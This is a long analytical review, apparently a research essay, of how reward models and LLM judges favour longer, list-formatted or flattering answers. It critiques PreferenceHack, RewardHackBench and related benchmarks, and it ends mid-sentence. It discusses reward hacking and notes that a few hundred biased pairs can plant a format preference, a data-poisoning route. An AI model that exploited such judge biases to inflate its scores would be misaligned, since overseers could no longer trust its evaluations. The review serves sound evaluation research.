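The mean of 52.5% on RM-Bench is higher than in 2024 only because it was averaged differently. RM-Bench gives equal weight to its four subjects (chat, code, mathematics and safety). The 2026 mean counts every pair equally, and a third of the pairs are about safety, where the five models averaged 85%, compared with 41% on mathematics, 32% on code and 26% on chat. With equal weights for the subjects, the mean falls to 46.0%, the same as for the top 20 models in 2024. The same model, InternLM2-7B-Reward, scores 45.1% in the 2024 paper and 58.3% in the 2026 paper.

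The subjects probably differ so much because the gap in quality between the paired answers is larger in some than in others. A bonus for style rarely outweighs the difference between refusing a dangerous request and complying with it, but a wrong step in a calculation or a false statement in a chat answer can affect the score much less, as in the Schrödinger's cat example.

Some newer models do better. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open reward models on the same hard pairs, and they scored between 44.4% and 69.4%, again with every pair counted equally. The top scorer was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B, from 2025. An older Skywork model with 8 billion parameters, more than twice as many, scored 54.7%. The newer model was also the only one of the eight to exceed 50% on all three of chat (55.0%), code (51.9%) and mathematics (62.5%), but it still got nearly half of the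 hard chat and code pairs wrong.

These are all open scalar models from 2024 and 2025 with at most 20 billion parameters. Their scores are weak evidence about the much larger LLM judges available in late 2026.

### Pairs in which people chose the shorter answer

Unlike RM-Bench, Arena-StyleConflict uses unedited answers and real votes from Chatbot Arena. Liu and colleagues selected 1,000 pairs from single-turn English conversations without code. In each pair, one answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much Markdown, but the voter preferred the shorter one. The five reward models scored the voter's choice higher in 20.3% to 50.7% of the pairs. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error is at most 1.6 points, so four of the models are far below 50%, and InternLM2-7B-Reward is indistinguishable from guessing.

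These scores probably overstate the bias, because people sometimes vote for the worse answer, and a test made only of pairs where the shorter answer won can include many of those mistakes. Suppose the longer answer is better in 600 of 1,000 pairs, and voters pick the better answer 75% of the time. The shorter answer then wins 300 votes correctly and 150 by mistake. A third of the labels in those 450 pairs would be wrong, so a perfect judge would score 67%. If the longer answer were better in 800 of the 1,000 pairs, a perfect judge would score only 43%.

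A score of 36% is therefore weaker evidence of bias than it appears. Scores near 20% are stronger evidence, because on these assumptions a perfect judge would score that low only if the longer answer were better more than nine times in ten. Mistaken votes also can't easily explain the differences between the models, because all five were scored on the same pairs with the same labels. But a model that always picked the shorter answer would also score well, because the test contains only conflict pairs.

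### Tests that cover several weaknesses at once

Liu and colleagues used the seven subsets of JudgeBiasBench (Zhou and colleagues, 2026) that cover superficial quality: length, authority, beauty, assertiveness, sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user), sentiment and concreteness. They give one pooled score per model, so the mean of 67.0% can't be attributed to length. InternLM2-7B-Reward was the best of the five models on Arena-StyleConflict but the worst on JudgeBiasBench, while the Qwen3 model was the best on JudgeBiasBench and the second worst on Arena-StyleConflict. A model's resistance to one kind of surface feature is evidently a poor guide to its resistance to others.

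RewardHackBench, which Liu and colleagues introduced in the HARVE paper, has 1,203 pairs in 13 subcategories. Eight reward models scored the better answer higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of the 967 test pairs. For the 784 pairs about law, policy and compliance, two attorneys drafted or revised the good answers, and GPT-5-mini rewrote each one to contain a single flaw without changing its length or structure. The flawed answers are on average only 1% longer, so length can explain very little of the models' errors.

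The benchmark mainly shows that a test can be hard even when the paired answers are equal in length. In pairs where the worse answer had appropriate caveats removed, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B preferred the better answer only 21.4% of the time, and correcting for length would not fix this. Another category, from an older test called LLMBar, contains polished answers that hide a mistake. The eight models were right on 71.5% to 88.1% of those pairs, but polish includes vocabulary and tone as well as layout, so these scores don't isolate format bias.

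### Formatting with the words held fixed

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested formatting by itself. They took answers that several small language models had written to Chatbot Arena prompts, selected those with a given feature, such as bold text or a list, and removed the feature to make the second answer of each pair. This gave them 200 pairs per feature, matched in content. With that many pairs, a win rate above 57% for the formatted version is unlikely to be chance.

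| Model (2024 or earlier) | Type | Win rate with bold text | Win rate with a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | LLM judge | 89.5% | 75.8% |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | Trained judge | 99.3% | 88.8% |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3-8B | Trained to compare two answers | 97.0% | 93.5% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | Reward model that scores several qualities | 98.0% | 50.5% |
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | Scalar reward model | 95.5% | 68.5% |
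| OffsetBias-RM-Llama-3-8B | FsfairX after training against other biases | 77.5% | 84.0% |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | Policy used as a reward model | 37.5% | 50.0% |

Six of the seven preferred bold text, and most of them nearly always did. ArmoRM had no clear preference for lists but an extreme one for bold text, so a tester who checked only lists would have missed this bias. The OffsetBias model shows that correcting some biases can make another worse. It was made by further training FsfairX on data designed to remove several other biases. Its preference for bold text weakened, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84.0%.

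A win rate above 50% may partly reflect a real difference in quality, particularly for lists. Removing the list markers can leave a run of short items that is harder to read than either the list or a properly written paragraph.

### Do people have the same preferences?

A reward model that prefers long, well-formatted answers may be accurately reflecting what people like. In about 50,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena that Zhang and colleagues examined, the preferred answers averaged 192 words and the others 160. People also tended to prefer answers with bold text and lists. GPT-4 had the same preferences, usually more strongly. In its AlpacaEval judgments, the preferred answers averaged 325 words and the others 239. But the answers in these pairs also differ in content, so the longer ones may have won because they were better.

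*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared how models and people judged controlled pairs of answers. It covered five features, including length and list-like structure, with 100 questions for each. GPT-4o generated the pairs using Reber and colleagues' double-rewrite method. The human judgment on each pair was the majority vote of three people. The models were four scalar reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and three LLM judges (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro).

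The reward models preferred the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7% and so usually favored the shorter one. The human figure is imprecise because only 89 pairs remained after the researchers excluded ties and three-way splits, but its 95% interval of roughly 24% to 44% is still well below the models' rate. The LLM judges also differed from people on length.

For structure, by contrast, the reward models preferred the structured answer in 89.5% of pairs, about as often as people did, and they disagreed with the human majority on fewer than one pair in six. These pairs are slightly in doubt because the paper's appendix repeats the prompt for removing flattery where it should give the prompt for removing structure. This is probably a copying mistake, since people would hardly have preferred one version so strongly if both had kept their lists.

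The result for length seems to conflict with Hu and colleagues' finding that people rarely chose a concise answer over a normal one. This is probably because the extra words were of different kinds. Hu and colleagues' normal answers contained more information than the concise ones, whereas Bharadwaj and colleagues told GPT-4o to make an answer longer and change nothing else, which encourages padding. In one of their examples, the claim that exercise "reduces stress" becomes one about "notable reductions in cortisol levels associated with stress". People seem to like detail and dislike padding, but the reward models tended to reward both.

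The objection is therefore much stronger for formatting than for length. If readers would choose lists 90% of the time, a reward model's 90% win rate for lists is not evidence of a fault, so 50% can be the wrong target even on matched pairs. But a preference for padding that readers dislike is a fault. The objection is also weak for the results on RM-Bench's code and mathematics pairs, because a program that fails its tests is worse than one that passes, however well its explanation is laid out.

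Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to correct the bias by training the reward models further on 1,000 new pairs, each with a good answer and a worse one that GPT-4o had made longer. Afterwards the models chose the longer answer 15.2 percentage points less often, which took them more than halfway to the human rate. But matching that rate isn't enough, because the models can still disagree with people on individual pairs. That disagreement fell by only 3.4 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 17.8 points to a rise of 11.0.

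Suppose the models had switched to the shorter answer in 15.2% of pairs, regardless of which answer people preferred. People preferred the shorter answer about 66% of the time and the longer one about 34%, so the models' disagreement with people would have fallen by 15.2 × (0.66 − 0.34), or about 5 points. The observed improvement was no larger than that. The test is too small to be conclusive, but there is no sign that the models learned to tell useful length from padding.

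### From the labels to the scores

These preferences may come from the training data, which for all four reward models in this experiment was a collection of preference pairs called Skywork. Bharadwaj and colleagues sampled 2,500 of these pairs and found that when only one answer was structured, it was labelled as preferred 65.5% of the time. The models chose the structured answer in 89.5% of the controlled pairs, so they appear to have exaggerated a tendency in the data.

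Part of this exaggeration is simple arithmetic. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a model that had learned only the 65.5% tendency would add

$$\ln\frac{0.655}{0.345} \approx 0.64$$

to the score of a structured answer. In a perfectly matched pair, nothing else would separate the two scores, so the structured answer would win every time. A moderate tendency in the labels can thus produce a unanimous verdict even if the model has learned the frequencies exactly.

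Across the five features, the reward models' verdicts had an average correlation of +0.36 with the presence of the feature, compared with −0.12 for human judgements on the same pairs. The models' preference for length is harder to explain by their training labels. Length had about the same correlation with the labels in the training sample as with human judgements on the controlled pairs, where people mostly preferred the shorter answer. So the labels in that sample don't seem to reward length, yet the models do. The preference may come from the language models the developers started with, or from other features that accompany length. A single correlation could also miss a preference that applies only to very short answers, like the one in Zhao and colleagues' curve.

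The bias may also depend on what annotators are asked to judge. For UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 pairs, GPT-4 rated each answer separately for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and the preferred answers were 13% longer than the others. In AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 gave a general verdict, they were 36% longer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that separate ratings direct attention away from format. This is plausible, but the two datasets also differed in their prompts and in the models that wrote the answers.

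### How little biased data is enough

Zhang and colleagues then deliberately produced a format bias. They took pairs from UltraFeedback, deleted every example that contained bold text or a list, and trained a reward model based on Llama-3-8B on the rest. They repeated the training with a small number of added pairs in which the two answers differed only in formatting and the label favoured the formatted one.

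| Biased pairs added, as a share of the data | Win rate with bold text (bold pairs added) | Win rate with a list (list pairs added) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

The dataset had about 71,600 pairs before the deletions, so 0.14% is at most about 100 pairs and 0.70% at most about 500. A hundred pairs were enough to create a clear preference for lists, while a strong preference for bold text took several times as many.

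The added pairs were unusually effective at producing the bias because their content was identical, so only formatting could explain the label. In ordinary preference data, formatted answers also differ from plain ones in correctness and detail, and a model can reduce its training error by learning those differences instead. The experiment shows how sensitive a reward model is to examples that isolate a surface preference, which would interest an attacker. It doesn't show that any dataset with 1% formatted answers will produce the same bias. Presumably a few hundred pairs with the opposite labels would produce a bias against lists just as quickly.

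Zhang and colleagues interpret the 57.5% in the first row as a bias toward bold text that remained after the deletions. With 200 pairs, that result is barely distinguishable from chance. If the bias is real, the reward model can't have learned it from formatted training examples. The most likely source is Llama-3-8B, which already used bold text and lists heavily in its answers.

### Learning who wrote the answer

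A reward model may also learn to favour a style because good answers happened to come in it. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for shortcuts of this kind in two datasets of human preferences. One of them, PRISM, has 57,900 pairs of answers from 21 language models. The other, which they call Community, has 137,000 pairs. They trained a small reward model, based on Llama-3.2-1B, on 25 different samples of each dataset, so that each pair was part of the training data for 20 of the resulting models and new to the other five. They could then measure how much each pair had to be memorised:

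$$\text{memorisation} = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{pair in training}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{pair held out})$$

For example, if models that trained on a pair give the right answer a probability of 0.9, and models that didn't train on it give 0.3, the difference is 0.6. The rest of the data teaches the models to prefer the wrong answer, and they choose the right one only if they train on that pair.

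In PRISM, the strongest predictor of memorisation was which language models had written the two answers. The reward models clearly favoured some of the 21 language models, mostly the ones that people also favoured. Their accuracy fell sharply on unseen pairs in which people had preferred the other answer to a favoured model's. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models associate a language model's stylistic habits with quality and have to memorise the exceptions. They report that the reward models also rely too heavily on differences in length on unseen pairs. A smaller replication with a larger Llama model led to the same conclusions, though the reward models in both experiments were much smaller than the largest ones.

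This suggests that format bias could arise even if no annotator cares about format. If stronger models generally use more headings and lists, as GPT-4o does, and also give more correct answers, their answers will win more often. A reward model can then lower its training error by scoring headings and lists higher. More careful annotators wouldn't prevent this, because the bias can arise even when every label is right. To prevent it, the training data would need enough pairs in which the better answer is the plainer one.

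## What does PreferenceHack test, and how sound are its pairs?

PreferenceHack gives a reward model a few examples in which the better answer is the plainer one, then tests whether they correct its preference for length and lists. The examples might work if reward models have this preference because the better answers in their training data are often longer and contain lists. Chai, Mitra and colleagues introduced PreferenceHack in the 2025 preprint of *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment*, and a later version appeared in the Findings of ACL in July 2026. The construction and scores below are from the preprint.

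The benchmark has six parts, called splits. Three contain only text and target length, format and positivity (an upbeat, flattering tone). The other three target the same features in image captions. Each split has 1,000 pairs. The first 80 serve as exemplars and the other 920 as the test. All the pairs are meant as conflict pairs, and a model gets one right if it prefers the answer without the surface feature.

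Chai and colleagues cite *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) for their choice of biases, and credit it in particular with the observation that answers in list form get inflated scores. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal found that an ensemble, a group of reward models whose scores are combined, is harder for a policy to exploit than a single reward model. But ensembles didn't eliminate the problem, because all the reward models in a group made similar errors.

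### How Chai and colleagues made the pairs

| Split | Prompt | Better answer | Worse answer, written by GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | A Reddit post | A person's short summary | A verbose, repetitive summary of the post |
| Format | A conversation with an assistant | The reply that people preferred | The other reply, as an unhelpful list of three items |
| Positivity | An instruction | The original answer | The same answer, made flattering and stripped of useful information |
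| Three image splits | An image | A correct caption | A wrong caption, made long, list-like or flattering |

The posts in the length split come from the TL;DR dataset, named after the label ("too long; didn't read") that Reddit users put on a brief summary of a long post. To get the worse summary, Chai and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the role of a lecturer who writes extremely long answers without new facts, then asked it to be "verbose and repetitive, but not that long, say 5 sentence". The code cuts the output off at 300 tokens. The preprint gives no average lengths, so we don't know how much the summaries differ in length, which makes the results hard to compare with those of other tests.

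The conversations in the format split come from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people compared an assistant's replies for helpfulness or harmlessness. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each rejected reply as three items beginning with "First", "Second" and so on, with instructions to sound fluent and plausible but give no real help. For the positivity split, Chai and colleagues sampled 1,000 instructions and answers from Alpaca, a dataset generated by a language model, and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the answers. The images come from SugarCrepe, which pairs each image with a correct caption and an incorrect one that has, for example, the wrong colour or number of objects.

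This account follows the supplement, which includes the code. According to the main text, GPT-4o-mini created the text splits by making incorrect answers longer, more structured or more positive while preserving their factual errors. But in the code for the length split, GPT-4o-mini is given no incorrect answer and summarises the post, with instructions not to introduce new facts. The positivity code starts from the good answer.

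The discrepancy matters most for length. If the main text is right, a judge that picks the longer answer has accepted a false statement, but if the code is right, it has picked an accurate but tedious summary, which is a much smaller mistake. The code is probably more reliable, because it specifies the data and the instructions. The main text also mentions seven splits and lists "numerical" and "orientation" biases that don't appear in the results. That passage may be left over from an earlier design.

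### Scores without exemplars

These are the three models' scores as judges without exemplars. Chai and colleagues don't state in the preprint how they prompted GPT-4o, but they presumably prompted it the same way as the other two.

| Judge | Length | Format | Positivity | Image + length | Image + format | Image + positivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.91% | 48.04% | 92.39% | 22.35% | 55.78% | 87.65% |
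| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.41% | 41.63% | 88.70% | 18.75% | 48.30% | 82.15% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 14.46% | 44.89% | 59.24% | 28.30% | 51.20% | 54.75% |

GPT-4o picked the short summary, which is labelled as better, in 36 of the 920 length pairs (4%), where guessing would give about 460. A score this far below chance means that GPT-4o could almost always tell the two summaries apart but chose the one labelled as worse.

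GPT-4o's 48.04% on format is much harder to interpret, because guessing could easily produce it. A judge could also score about 50% by recognising the better reply in half of the pairs and being swayed by the list format in the other half. A judge that always picked the first answer would score about 50% too, because Chai and colleagues randomised the order. They don't report showing each pair in both orders, which would have revealed a preference for the first answer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B score below 50% on format by more than chance would explain, so they seem to favour the lists, but far less than they favour the long summaries.

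LLaVA-OneVision-7B has the highest of the three length scores but appears to be the weakest judge. On RewardBench it was right 57.9% of the time, compared with 72.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 87.6% for GPT-4o. It also scored only 59.24% on positivity, where the other two do well. A judge that decides partly at random will have a less extreme score on any set of conflict pairs, whatever its bias, so the high length score may not mean that LLaVA-OneVision-7B is less biased.

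Chai and colleagues also tried taking a majority vote over three evaluations by the same model. Voting helps when a model's errors vary from one attempt to the next. On length, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 1.41% with or without voting, and LLaVA-OneVision-7B improved only from 14.46% to 15.43%. The errors appear to be consistent, and voting can't remove an error that every vote shares. Eisenstein and colleagues found the same problem with ensembles of reward models.

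The scoring method made more difference. With the probability of a "Yes" token as the score, Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 17.72% on length and LLaVA-OneVision-7B got 45.54%. The second figure may reflect a weaker ability to tell the summaries apart rather than less bias, since the same method gave LLaVA-OneVision-7B only 49.1% on RewardBench. The paper also describes the method inconsistently. The main text describes a yes-or-no question about a single answer, but the code printed for this method shows the model both answers and asks for "A" or "B". Which version produced the scores matters because seeing the two summaries side by side probably makes the difference in length more noticeable.

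### Is the longer summary the worse answer?

The length scores are the most striking result in the table, but they depend on the assumption that the short summary is better. Suppose someone writes a long Reddit post about a roommate who has stopped paying rent. The TL;DR is "Roommate owes me two months' rent, should I kick him out?" GPT-4o-mini's five sentences say that the writer is in a difficult position, that the roommate has not paid, that the unpaid rent is causing stress, that they used to be friends, and that the writer does not know what to do about the unpaid rent. The TL;DR is the better summary for most purposes, because a reader wants the point of the post without having to read it.

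But the judge may not have known that the task was to summarise. Chai and colleagues write that they used the posts as the prompts, and their code shows each prompt to the judge under the label "User Question". The code doesn't add an instruction to summarise, although GPT-4o-mini received one when it wrote the long version. The instruction could be stored with the posts in the data, but readers can't check this from the paper alone, because the preprint gives no address for the "official repository" of the definitive code.

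If the instruction is missing, the judge's input is a person's problem and two replies that offer no advice. Preferring the longer reply would be reasonable, because it at least acknowledges the situation, while the TL;DR only repeats the question.

The criteria in the judge prompt also favour the longer summary. Chai and colleagues ask the judge to consider how deep, detailed and creative each answer is, as well as whether it is accurate, relevant and helpful. They also tell it to ignore surface features such as length and tone. Concision isn't among the criteria. The instruction to GPT-4o-mini not to introduce new facts rules out facts that are absent from the post but allows facts that the TL;DR omits. In the example, the longer summary mentions the friendship and the TL;DR doesn't. A judge that follows the prompt could therefore prefer the longer summary for its detail while ignoring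 its length. This split can't separate the effects of length and information, which Hu and colleagues distinguish.

Human-written summaries (TL;DRs) of Reddit posts are also not a very high standard, so we can't assume they are better than a language model's. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models on people's comparisons of summaries, and people preferred the models' summaries to the human ones in this same dataset. *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022) puts the models' success rate at 61%.

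That finding is a weaker objection than it appears, because Stiennon and colleagues trained their models to write good summaries, whereas Chai and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini for tedious ones. Models without such training have also done much worse against human writers. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), human evaluators preferred GPT-3's summaries to human ones only 19% of the time, and those of InstructGPT, a version trained to follow instructions, 35% of the time. GPT-4o-mini is more capable than either, so some of its summaries may be better than a careless TL;DR even when it is prompted to be repetitive.

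Occasional wrong labels of this kind could not explain the scores. Qwen2.5-VL-7B picked the shorter summary only 13 times, so even if the longer one were better in 20% of the pairs, the model would still have been wrong in at least 78% of all pairs. The judge prompt and the possible lack of an instruction are more serious problems because they would affect every pair in the same direction. The score of 1.41% is overwhelming evidence that Qwen2.5-VL-7B prefers these longer summaries, but much weaker evidence that the preference is a mistake.

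A small change to the test would help separate these explanations. The tester could add "Summarise this post in one or two sentences" to each prompt and replace depth and level of detail with accuracy and concision. If GPT-4o still picked the long summary in nearly every pair, that would be strong evidence of length bias. If its score rose to 80%, most of the apparent bias would have come from the wording of the task.

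### Unhelpful lists and empty praise

The label is probably right more often in the format split, because the list answer began as a reply that a person had rejected, and GPT-4o-mini then removed anything helpful from it. An attentive judge should easily recognize it as the worse answer, so it is surprising that none of the three judges scored above 50%.

The list format may not be the only reason. HH-RLHF dates from 2022 and its replies come from older assistants, whereas GPT-4o-mini wrote the lists and was told to make them fluent. A judge may prefer the newer model's polished writing regardless of format. GPT-4o might also favour text by a model from its own family, although that wouldn't explain why Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B did no better. The lists may also be longer than the competing replies, since Chai and colleagues didn't hold length fixed.

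Two more comparisons would show how much the list format contributes. In one, the judge would compare the preferred reply with the original rejected reply, to measure how well the judge agrees with the annotators before any rewriting. In the other, GPT-4o-mini would rewrite the rejected reply as an unhelpful paragraph. If GPT-4o scored 75% against the paragraphs and 48% against the lists, the format would account for the 27-point difference. The preprint reports neither comparison, so its format scores combine the effect of the list with the effects of the rewriting.

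Some labels in this split may also be wrong. In part of HH-RLHF, people tried to get harmful answers out of an assistant and marked the more harmful of two replies, so the less harmful one counts as the chosen reply. For example, if a user asks how to pick a neighbour's lock, the chosen reply might give vague hints and the rejected one full instructions. Rewriting the rejected reply so that it gives "no real help" makes it harmless, and it may well then be better than the chosen one. Chai and colleagues don't state whether their 1,000 conversations include this part of the dataset. If they do, an accurate judge would be marked wrong on some of those pairs.

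The positivity split has nearly the opposite problem. Its labels are very likely right, because GPT-4o-mini was explicitly told to leave out useful information, but this also makes the test easy. Asked for the disadvantages of working from home, GPT-4o-mini might praise the question and list none. GPT-4o's score of 92.39% shows that it prefers an answer to a non-answer. A judge with a strong bias toward flattery could still pass, because the missing content would lower its rating of the flattering answer more than the tone would raise it.

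For the same reason, the three text scores can't be used to rank the biases. The worse answer loses almost no content in the length split and nearly all of it in the positivity split. GPT-4o's scores make it look extremely biased towards length, moderately biased towards lists and barely biased towards positivity, but its positivity score might have been far lower if the flattering answers had kept their useful information.

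### Wrong captions

The image splits could avoid the main weakness of the length split, because the longer caption is supposed to be false. A caption that describes a red car as blue is worse however much detail it contains, so depth can't justify choosing it. All three judges scored higher on image pairs with long captions than on the long summaries, as one would expect if a factual error gave them another reason to pick the short answer. They still scored only 19% to 28%, far below chance. Taken at face value, these scores are better evidence of length bias than the more extreme scores for text. Some of the errors may still come from misreading the image, since a model that can't tell the car is red can judge the captions only by their wording.

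The PreferenceHack scores may be unreliable because the printed code passes an empty list of images to the judge. Without the image, no judge could tell which caption was correct. The code for Multimodal RewardBench, another benchmark in the same paper, does load the images. Chai and colleagues describe the printed code as illustrative and may well have used another version for the image splits, but the paper doesn't include one.

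Eight of the nine image scores in the table also can't be percentages of correct verdicts on 920 pairs. GPT-4o's image score is 22.35%, but 205 correct verdicts would give 22.28% and 206 would give 22.39%. Only LLaVA-OneVision-7B's 51.20% is possible. All nine text scores are possible, such as GPT-4o's 3.91%, which is 36 correct verdicts. The image splits may have had a different number of test pairs, or the scores may be averages of some kind. Whatever the reason, the preprint's description of the image test is incomplete.

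Some of the long, list-like and flattering captions may also no longer be false. The positivity instructions tell GPT-4o-mini to leave out useful information, which could include the colour of the car. A flattering caption that omits the colour is uninformative but not false. Chai and colleagues write that the treatment preserves the errors, but they don't report having checked.

### What a human check would add

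The preprint reports no human check of the pairs in any split. A small check would be enough, with three people judging 100 pairs from each split, without seeing the labels and with the task clearly stated. If the majority agreed with the label on 90 of the 100 length pairs, the 95% interval for the true rate of agreement would run from about 84% to 96%, enough to dismiss most of the doubts about the short summaries. If they agreed on only 60, a perfect score on the split would no longer be a sensible target. Liu and colleagues similarly had annotators confirm the factual errors in the chat pairs of RM-Bench.

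Chai and colleagues also didn't test a trained scalar reward model on PreferenceHack. GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B are all general models from 2024 or early 2025, and two of them are small. Their scores are only indirect evidence about the models that developers most often use in RLHF. Testing a scalar model without exemplars would take little compute, since it only has to score each answer once, and would remove the conflict over depth and detail, because a scalar model has no judge prompt. The instruction to summarise would matter just as much, because without it the model would score a TL;DR as a reply to someone asking for advice about a roommate.

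## Do exemplars in the prompt reduce the bias?

On PreferenceHack, eight exemplars in the prompt made two small judges slightly less likely to pick the long summary over the short one, but both still picked the long one in more than three-quarters of the pairs. With lists, the exemplars reduced one judge's bias but increased the other's. Larger judges gained more from exemplars in a test of other biases, although part of that gain seems to come from a shortcut.

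### What the judge reads

For the eight-shot test in *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment*, Chai and colleagues drew eight exemplars at random from each split's 80 training pairs and put them between the instructions and the pair the judge had to decide. The layout below uses an invented exemplar in the style of the length split.

| Part of the prompt | Content |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Compare the responses for helpfulness, accuracy, depth, detail and so on. Ignore length, style and tone. Explain the comparison briefly, then give a verdict. |
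| Exemplar 1, question | My neighbour's dog barks from midnight until four. I've spoken to him twice and he laughed both times. I start work at six and I'm exhausted. |
| Exemplar 1, response A | The writer has a neighbour, and this neighbour has a dog that barks. The barking happens at night, when the writer would like to sleep. Because of the barking, the writer is not sleeping, and this is a problem for the writer. |
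| Exemplar 1, response B | Neighbour's dog barks all night and he won't listen. What can I do? |
| Exemplar 1, verdict | Correct: B |
| Exemplars 2 to 8 | Seven more pairs in the same form |
| Test pair | A new post and two new summaries, with no verdict |

In every length exemplar, the shorter summary is correct. The eight verdicts therefore fit two rules, "pick the more useful summary" and "pick the shorter summary". A judge that adopted the second rule would score close to 100% on the test pairs, so a low score means it learned neither rule.

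### Scores with and without exemplars

| Split | Judge | No exemplars | Eight exemplars | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.41% | 8.70% | +7.3 (+5.3 to +9.3) |
| Length | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 14.46% | 23.15% | +8.7 (+5.1 to +12.2) |
| Format | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.63% | 47.39% | +5.8 (+1.2 to +10.3) |
| Format | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 44.89% | 37.50% | −7.4 (−11.9 to −2.9) |
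| Positivity | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 88.70% | 87.28% | −1.4 (−4.4 to +1.6) |
| Positivity | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 59.24% | 57.17% | −2.1 (−6.6 to +2.4) |

The intervals treat the two runs as unrelated samples of 920 pairs. Both runs used the same pairs, so the real uncertainty is probably smaller.

All four changes on length and format are larger than sampling error, but none brings a judge above chance. Qwen2.5-VL-7B went from 13 correct verdicts on length to 80, with 840 still wrong. Its 47.39% on format is close enough to 50% that it could be guessing. LLaVA-OneVision-7B became clearly worse at rejecting the unhelpful lists, even though its prompt included eight such lists marked as wrong.

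The image splits changed in the same directions as the text splits. The only score to rise past 50% was Qwen2.5-VL-7B's on captions in list form, which went from 48.30% to 53.85%. LLaVA-OneVision-7B's score on the same captions fell from 51.20% to 45.65%. Both changes are weak evidence, because it isn't clear how many pairs the image scores cover or whether the judges saw the images.

Both judges' length scores rose more when Chai and colleagues switched to scoring with token probabilities, without exemplars, than when they added exemplars.

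### Less biased, or only less decisive?

A score far below 50% will rise if the judge starts to guess. Suppose the exemplars confused LLaVA-OneVision-7B so much that it guessed on a quarter of the pairs and judged the rest as before. Its expected score on length would be

$$0.75 \times 14.46\% + 0.25 \times 50\% \approx 23.3\%$$

and the same calculation for positivity gives 56.9%. The actual scores were 23.15% and 57.17%, so guessing could account for both changes without any reduction in bias. It can't account for the fall on format, because guessing never moves a score away from 50%.

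Guessing explains Qwen2.5-VL-7B's scores less well. Guessing on 15% of the pairs would produce its 8.70% on length, but would also lower its positivity score to about 83%, below the 87.28% it scored. So it probably became slightly less biased toward the long summaries. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the exemplars differ between the splits. The positivity exemplars agree with what the judge already preferred, which may have kept that score high.

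RewardBench, whose pairs don't target a particular bias, also suggests that the exemplars confused one judge and not the other.

| RewardBench section | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, none | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, eight | LLaVA-OneVision-7B, none | LLaVA-OneVision-7B, eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 88.16% | 87.72% | 82.89% | 43.42% |
| Chat Hard | 58.59% | 61.35% | 40.49% | 45.09% |
| Reasoning | 70.64% | 73.02% | 52.81% | 49.65% |
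| Safety | 75.90% | 80.00% | 68.85% | 58.69% |
| Overall | 71.97% | 74.56% | 57.93% | 50.71% |

With eight exemplars, LLaVA-OneVision-7B did no better overall than guessing. Its accuracy on ordinary chat pairs, its easiest section, fell by 39 points, so the exemplars probably didn't improve its judgment on PreferenceHack. Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved by 2.6 points overall.

These directions don't hold in general. On Multimodal RewardBench, whose prompts include images, LLaVA-OneVision-7B rose from 48.04% to 51.57% with exemplars, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 66.88% to 65.98%. Chai and colleagues also tested the 2-billion-parameter granite-vision-3.1-2b on RewardBench, but it scored 50.71% without exemplars and 50.02% with them, so it seems too weak a judge for the comparison to mean much.

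### Weaknesses of the comparison

The two judges tested with eight-shot prompts have 7 billion parameters each. Chai and colleagues give no eight-shot result for GPT-4o, the strongest judge they tested, although adding exemplars to its prompt would have been easy.

The exemplars also contradict the instructions. Chai and colleagues ask the judge to explain its comparison before giving a verdict, but each exemplar goes straight from the two responses to the verdict. A judge that imitates the exemplars will skip the explanation, so the eight-shot prompt may remove the explanation as well as add exemplars. Skipping it may not reduce accuracy much. On RewardBench, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 70.18% when it had to reason step by step, slightly less than with the standard judge prompt. It is unknown whether an explanation makes this judge more or less biased toward length.

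A smaller inconsistency is that the printed instructions put the verdict in single brackets, while the exemplars use double brackets. This may be a typesetting error, since Chai and colleagues warn that punctuation in the printed code can differ from the original. The difference would matter if the program that read the verdicts accepted only one form. The paper includes the code that builds the prompts but not the code that reads the answers, so we don't know what happened when a judge gave no readable verdict. If those cases counted as errors, they could explain why LLaVA-OneVision-7B scored below 50% on chat and even lower on format.

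Choosing exemplars at random is also a weakness, but the printed code makes it less serious by drawing a separate set of eight for each test pair. The scores therefore average over hundreds of different sets and don't depend on one lucky or unlucky draw. They provide little evidence of what a carefully chosen set could do, such as eight clear cases, each with a sentence on why the longer answer is worse.

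### Exemplars that explain the verdict

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, used exemplars of this kind, but not for length or format. They tested four other biases:

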